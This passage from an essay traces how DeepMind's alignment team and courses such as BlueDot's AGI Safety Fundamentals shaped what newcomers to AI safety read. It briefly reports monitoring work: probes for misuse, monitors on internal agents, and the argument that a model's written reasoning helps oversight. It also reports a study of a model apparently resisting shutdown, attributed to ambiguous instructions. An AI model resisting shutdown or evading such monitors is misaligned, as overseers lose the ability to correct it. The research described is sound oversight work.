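Shah and Farquhar call the period since 2024 "the midgame", in which the team concentrates on getting its methods into Google's products. It used to prefer ideas that might work for superhuman AI and to avoid work that was urgent for Gemini, because such work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers.

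They give three reasons for the change. Today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will greatly speed up AI research that improvements to them will carry over. Choices made now may also affect later models, as seems to have happened with human-readable reasoning. And if progress is very fast, the next few versions of Gemini may do AI research themselves, so those are the models that need to be aligned.

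Interpretability changed the most. In 2024 the team concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a model's internal activity into parts people can understand. The results on practical tasks were mostly disappointing, and the researchers moved most of their effort elsewhere. They have since helped Google equip its products with probes, simple detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Others on the team worked with Google's security staff to add monitors to the AI agents the company uses internally.

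The team still did some theory, including the work on debate and the proof about world models. But assistance games were a poor fit for its priorities because they had still largely been studied in simple settings.

### What happened to the assistance game

The simplest explanation is that the researchers dropped assistance games. This fits Shah, who had moved away from the premise of his thesis before leaving Berkeley, and probably Emmons and Jenner, who took up monitoring. It fits the team less well, because there is no public evidence that the team ever adopted them. It doesn't fit Dragan either. In 2024 she described her aims in CHAI's vocabulary of uncertain human preferences, and her organisation included a group on differing values. A year later she and Russell, with others, published *AssistanceZero*, which tried to scale up assistance games. She kept working on them, but apparently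 through Berkeley.

Another possibility is that training on human feedback absorbed the agenda. Berkeley's theory of reward-rational choice supports this, since it also covers a person's preference between two answers. On that view, every company that trains a chatbot on human ratings is doing a simple version of what CHAI proposed. But DeepMind and OpenAI had published the method in 2017 without help from the later recruits. The usual version also leaves out the distinctive feature of assistance games, which is lasting uncertainty that gives the model a reason to ask or defer. *AssistanceZero* presented its approach as an alternative to feedback training, so the researchers evidently didn't think such training had absorbed the agenda.

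A third explanation is that language models changed the problem for everyone. They learned from text much of the common sense that Berkeley's household robots had lacked, and they made other questions more urgent, such as whether a model is hiding something. This explains why Jenner began testing monitors while he was still at Berkeley, and why DeepMind's older staff also moved to language models. It is the best explanation of what the team works on now, and it doesn't depend on whether the Berkeley researchers persuaded their colleagues in London.

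But it can't explain Shah's own change of mind, which had begun by mid-2019, a year before OpenAI released GPT-3 and well before chatbots were in wide use.

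## What newcomers have read since the newsletter stopped

By the time the last issue of the Alignment Newsletter came out in July 2022, newcomers could also enter the field through AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course designed by Richard Ngo, who had written summaries for the newsletter. Dan Hendrycks, the other early contributor, went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with its own courses and newsletters. The newsletter's first two recruits therefore shaped much of what newcomers read next, but they included little of CHAI's research.

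### A course from Cambridge

In late 2020 Ngo was a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, where a group met to discuss papers on AI safety. Beginners couldn't follow the discussion and often didn't come back, and the experienced members kept having to explain the same ideas. Ngo offered to put existing articles into a sensible order. Ten leaders of similar groups tried his list in early 2021. That summer Dewi Erwan, who ran the programme, opened it to applicants worldwide. The organisers expected about 50 applications and got more than 250.

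Participants read for about two hours a week, then met online in small groups with a facilitator who knew the subject. The first half of the course covered reasons to worry about AGI, and the second half covered possible solutions. After seven weeks, they could spend a month on their own project.

An earlier project, RAISE, tried to write its own teaching material and failed. Its organiser later concluded that the Cambridge course succeeded because Ngo used existing texts. This made the course quick to produce, but Ngo could only teach what somebody had already explained well.

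The sources give few details about Ngo's employers. The course website's *AI Alignment Fast-Track* credits the curriculum to AI Safety Fundamentals' advisers from the University of Cambridge and OpenAI, without naming them. A participant's notes, Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, describe Ngo as "from OpenAI/DeepMind" but give no dates. He evidently had ties to both companies, but the notes don't establish whether he was at DeepMind while writing for the newsletter.

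The same team has run the course as BlueDot Impact since the round that began in February 2023, according to BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*. The current version, *Technical AI Safety*, is free and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022, and that hundreds of them now work on making AI go well.

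Those numbers don't show how many would have entered the field anyway. One of BlueDot's founders has acknowledged that people who apply for such a course are already interested. After the summer round of 2021, participants said on average that they were 10% more likely to pursue a career in AI safety. But only 83 of the 168 answered, and they gave their earlier and later intentions in the same questionnaire, so they were relying on memory for the earlier ones.

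### Whose work the course assigned

*Technical AI Safety Reading List* is another group's undated adaptation of an early version of Ngo's syllabus. Ngo's late-2022 syllabus is available in full. Comparing the core readings in both with those in seven lessons of today's course gives a rough idea of which organisations newcomers have learned from. The lessons cover the basic problem, training methods, tests for dangerous behaviour and interpretability.

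| Research led by | Early list | Late 2022 | Seven current lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepMind | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 1 | At least 4 |
| Others, plus essays, talks and explainers | 19 | 24 | At most 23 |
| Total | 21 | 37 | 29 |

These counts exclude the optional introduction to machine learning and depend on some judgement calls. For example, the method for learning from human preferences is counted under OpenAI because Ngo assigned OpenAI's post about it, although DeepMind researchers helped develop it.

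The zero for CHAI in the early list is a little misleading, because two of the required essays were by people who were at CHAI when they wrote them. Shah wrote about whether humans will build AI that pursues goals, and Andrew Critch wrote about catastrophes that many AI systems could cause together. Students also had to read a short account of assistance games by Alex Flint, who was not at CHAI. The original paper on assistance games was optional.

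The early list also included three of Shah's summaries as optional readings. They covered Russell's book *Human Compatible* (summarized in issue #69 of the newsletter), Eric Drexler's argument that advanced AI may take the form of many separate services, and Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. None of these summaries is in the late-2022 syllabus.

By then, students were more likely to read the case against CHAI's approach than about the approach itself. In a core reading, Paul Christiano argued that inferring human values would probably remain hard even with plenty of data about human behaviour. The assistance-game paper came last in that week's further readings. Ngo wrote in his notes that the method might work even on tasks people can't evaluate, but he thought the theoretical case for this relied on "implausibly accurate models of human (ir)rationality". This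 is close to Carey's objection to the off-switch game. The further readings also included the theory of reward-rational choice and a competition, led by Shah, to train agents in the video game *Minecraft* from human feedback.

Shah's DeepMind paper on goal misgeneralization was also a further reading. The core reading on it was the earlier paper by Langosco and others, which included the agent that ran past its coin. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* devoted a full week to the subject.

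Ngo had a connection with OpenAI, so its large share of the 2022 syllabus raises the same question as Shah's coverage of DeepMind. But someone with no ties to the company might have chosen much the same readings. Ngo often assigned blog posts instead of papers to keep the reading short, and OpenAI had published readable posts on most of the methods he wanted to teach. It had also done the first experiments on several of those methods.

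Only about eight of the 21 required readings in the early list were still core readings in late 2022, counting different versions of the same text as one. None of the 37 core readings from late 2022 is a core reading in the seven current lessons. Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* is still an optional reading in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*. The older syllabus had a week that included MIRI's theory of idealised agents, but BlueDot later removed it.

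DeepMind's work is easier to find in BlueDot Impact's present course than CHAI's. In *Unit 2*, the first core reading in the lesson on newer safety techniques is DeepMind's 2025 statement of its approach. The lesson allows 25 minutes for this paper and two other texts. Since the paper is more than 100 pages long, most students can read only a small part of it.

The course also changes often. In one outline of BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, students choose whether to study safety testing at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Another outline swaps the order of two units and has no DeepMind option.

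### Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety

CHAI lists Hendrycks among its former doctoral students. In 2022 he and his colleagues announced a course on machine-learning safety. They praised Ngo's course as the best conceptual overview but wanted to teach experimental research, with lectures and assignments like those of a university course. They also thought most introductions would put off many machine-learning researchers by assuming too much sympathy for the idea that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

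His centre, the Center for AI Safety, also teaches people with no technical background. Its textbook and online course, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, explains how current AI works, why many experts fear large-scale harm and what society can do about it.

The Center for AI Safety divides its newsletters in a similar way. The website of its *AI Safety Newsletter* directs readers who want "highly technical safety news" to the *ML Safety Newsletter*, a separate publication by Hendrycks. Shah had sent all his subscribers the same newsletter.

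### Attempts at another newsletter

In October 2022, three months after Shah's last issue, Esben Kran of Apart Research, a group that runs weekend research competitions, announced the *ML Safety Updates*. The series would summarise the past week's research and advertise opportunities in the field through a weekly newsletter, podcast and video. Kran had already been making the videos, each four to six minutes long, for seven weeks. In the announcement, *Newsletter for Alignment Research*, he wrote that the weekly deadline created a real risk of misrepresenting someone's work. An index of that month's posts, reproduced on the page of *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), shows no comments on the announcement.

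The series didn't last. *Apart Research*, an entry in Reletter's newsletter directory, lists 31 issues, the last from about three years ago, though it still labels the newsletter "active" and weekly. Shah had managed 173 issues, but few people have both the time and the expertise to write such a newsletter every week.

Careers advisers now recommend several sources in place of a single digest. 80,000 Hours' *Technical AI safety upskilling resources* suggests keeping up through the top recent papers on the Alignment Forum, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter and a selection of Twitter accounts, among other sources. It also recommends four podcasts, including one on existential risk from AI by Daniel Filan, who did his doctorate at CHAI. Another 80,000 Hours guide, *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025), lists 67 resources, including BlueDot's course.

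The field has also become too large for one person to cover. Shah estimated that it had 100 to 200 researchers in 2019. In October 2026 Erwan told BlueDot Impact's blog that two to three thousand people were working full time on making AI go well, though the two estimates don't count exactly the same people.

### What DeepMind's team teaches directly

Newcomers can now learn about DeepMind's alignment work from the team itself. The team's shortest introduction is a 75-minute course of short talks and exercises, with a workbook, on the alignment problems researchers expect as AI becomes more capable. *Self-study*, an independent list of courses and reading lists, includes it. In 75 minutes, newcomers can learn what the team is worried about, but they don't have time to compare its views with anyone else's.

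The 2025 statement of approach is much more detailed, and Shah and Farquhar also use it to organise the team's work. Their blog adds shorter accounts of recent research. They decide what to include, as Shah did with the newsletter, but they cover only their own group's work. They report some failures, such as the disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, but readers have to look elsewhere for an outsider's opinion.

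The blog is most useful when it explains why the team changed direction. A few years ago, Shah and Farquhar often heard that a language model's written reasoning was useless for monitoring, because it didn't always reflect how the model had reached its answer. They replied that this mostly happens on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need to write anything down. On a hard enough task, it can't reach the answer without writing out the steps, so the text must contain relevant information. They accept that this doesn't prove people will understand the text. The argument is prominent in the position paper on monitoring that DeepMind researchers wrote with people from many other organisations. That paper is now a core reading in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*.

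The team also released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for studying the inner workings of Gemma 3, one of Google's openly available models. Students can use the tools without access to Google's private systems.

Mentoring is the most demanding thing the team offers. Shah and Farquhar say they and their colleagues have advised more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years, some of it through MATS.

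The team's interpretability researchers investigated why a model seemed to resist being shut down. They found that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour, and that the model wasn't trying to preserve itself. They then supervised outside researchers who were developing this kind of investigation, which they call model forensics, into a field. Their study is a core reading in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, so a newcomer can read about the problem on the course and later work on it with the same researchers.

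### An editor, a syllabus or a mentor

Shah chose articles because they contained something new, and later because they fitted his understanding of alignment. Ngo needed texts that answered a particular week's question and took five minutes to about half an hour to read. These requirements favour clear essays over difficult papers, which may partly explain why CHAI's mathematical work became optional. A mentor chooses, or helps to choose, a problem that someone can make progress on in a few months. At DeepMind, the choice probably also reflects what the team wants to find out.

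The newsletter was the most up to date of the three when it came out, but mistakes in old issues, such as the one about Chinchilla, could go uncorrected. Ngo's archived syllabus opens with a warning that it is obsolete, and BlueDot has replaced nearly all of its readings. A mentor can pass on results before anyone publishes them, which matters at DeepMind, where most of the recent experimental work on debate is still unpublished.

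Newcomers can see whose judgement they are taking on most easily in the newsletter, because Shah wrote his opinions under his own name, though he sometimes left out claims he disagreed with. A syllabus conveys judgement mostly through its choice of readings. Christiano wrote or co-wrote at least six of the 37 core readings of late 2022, and Ngo wrote four.

In 2021 Ngo made Shah's essay on goal-directed AI optional reading. Someone who had taken the first round objected that the remaining core readings for that week all assumed advanced AI would have large-scale goals. This person had assumed the same until an essay by Ngo in the earlier syllabus showed that it wasn't logically necessary. Ngo agreed that students should consider the question, but he had trouble finding a reading he was happy with and settled on part of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. That report explains why such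 systems seem likely to arise, whereas Shah had doubted that future AI would divide neatly into a goal and an intelligence. Students who read only the core texts now saw less of the sceptical side.

Ngo tried to stop students from simply adopting his views. He set discussion questions about how convincing an argument was, and warned in a follow-up syllabus, *Alignment 201 curriculum*, that they shouldn't assume a consensus on any line of research. He also suggested summarising or criticising a reading as a project. In *Summaries Alignment Fundamentals Curriculum*, a reader working full time in another field summarised most of the 2022 core texts, often adding opinions, and warned that many of the summaries probably contained mistakes.

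A syllabus can also present opposing views together, which was harder for the newsletter because of Shah's rule against strong criticism. In BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, an interview with DeepMind's Neel Nanda about interpretability comes directly before an essay Hendrycks co-wrote that calls the search for a mechanistic understanding of AI "misguided". The optional readings include three more pieces critical of such work. Students who read these will know that the subject is disputed and can argue about it with their group.

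Mentors can correct a student's own mistakes, which a newsletter or reading list can't. They also have more influence over what the student considers worth working on. Outsiders can't easily see that influence, because published papers show the results and not the advice. Students can limit any one mentor's influence by working with several, as Nanda did when he spent a year moving between groups.

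Few newcomers get that far. Seventy projects in two years is a lot for a research team, but BlueDot has taught more than 10,000 people in about four years. Nanda recommends its course as a low-commitment way to learn about AGI safety. Most of its students will know DeepMind's team only from the few readings BlueDot assigns.
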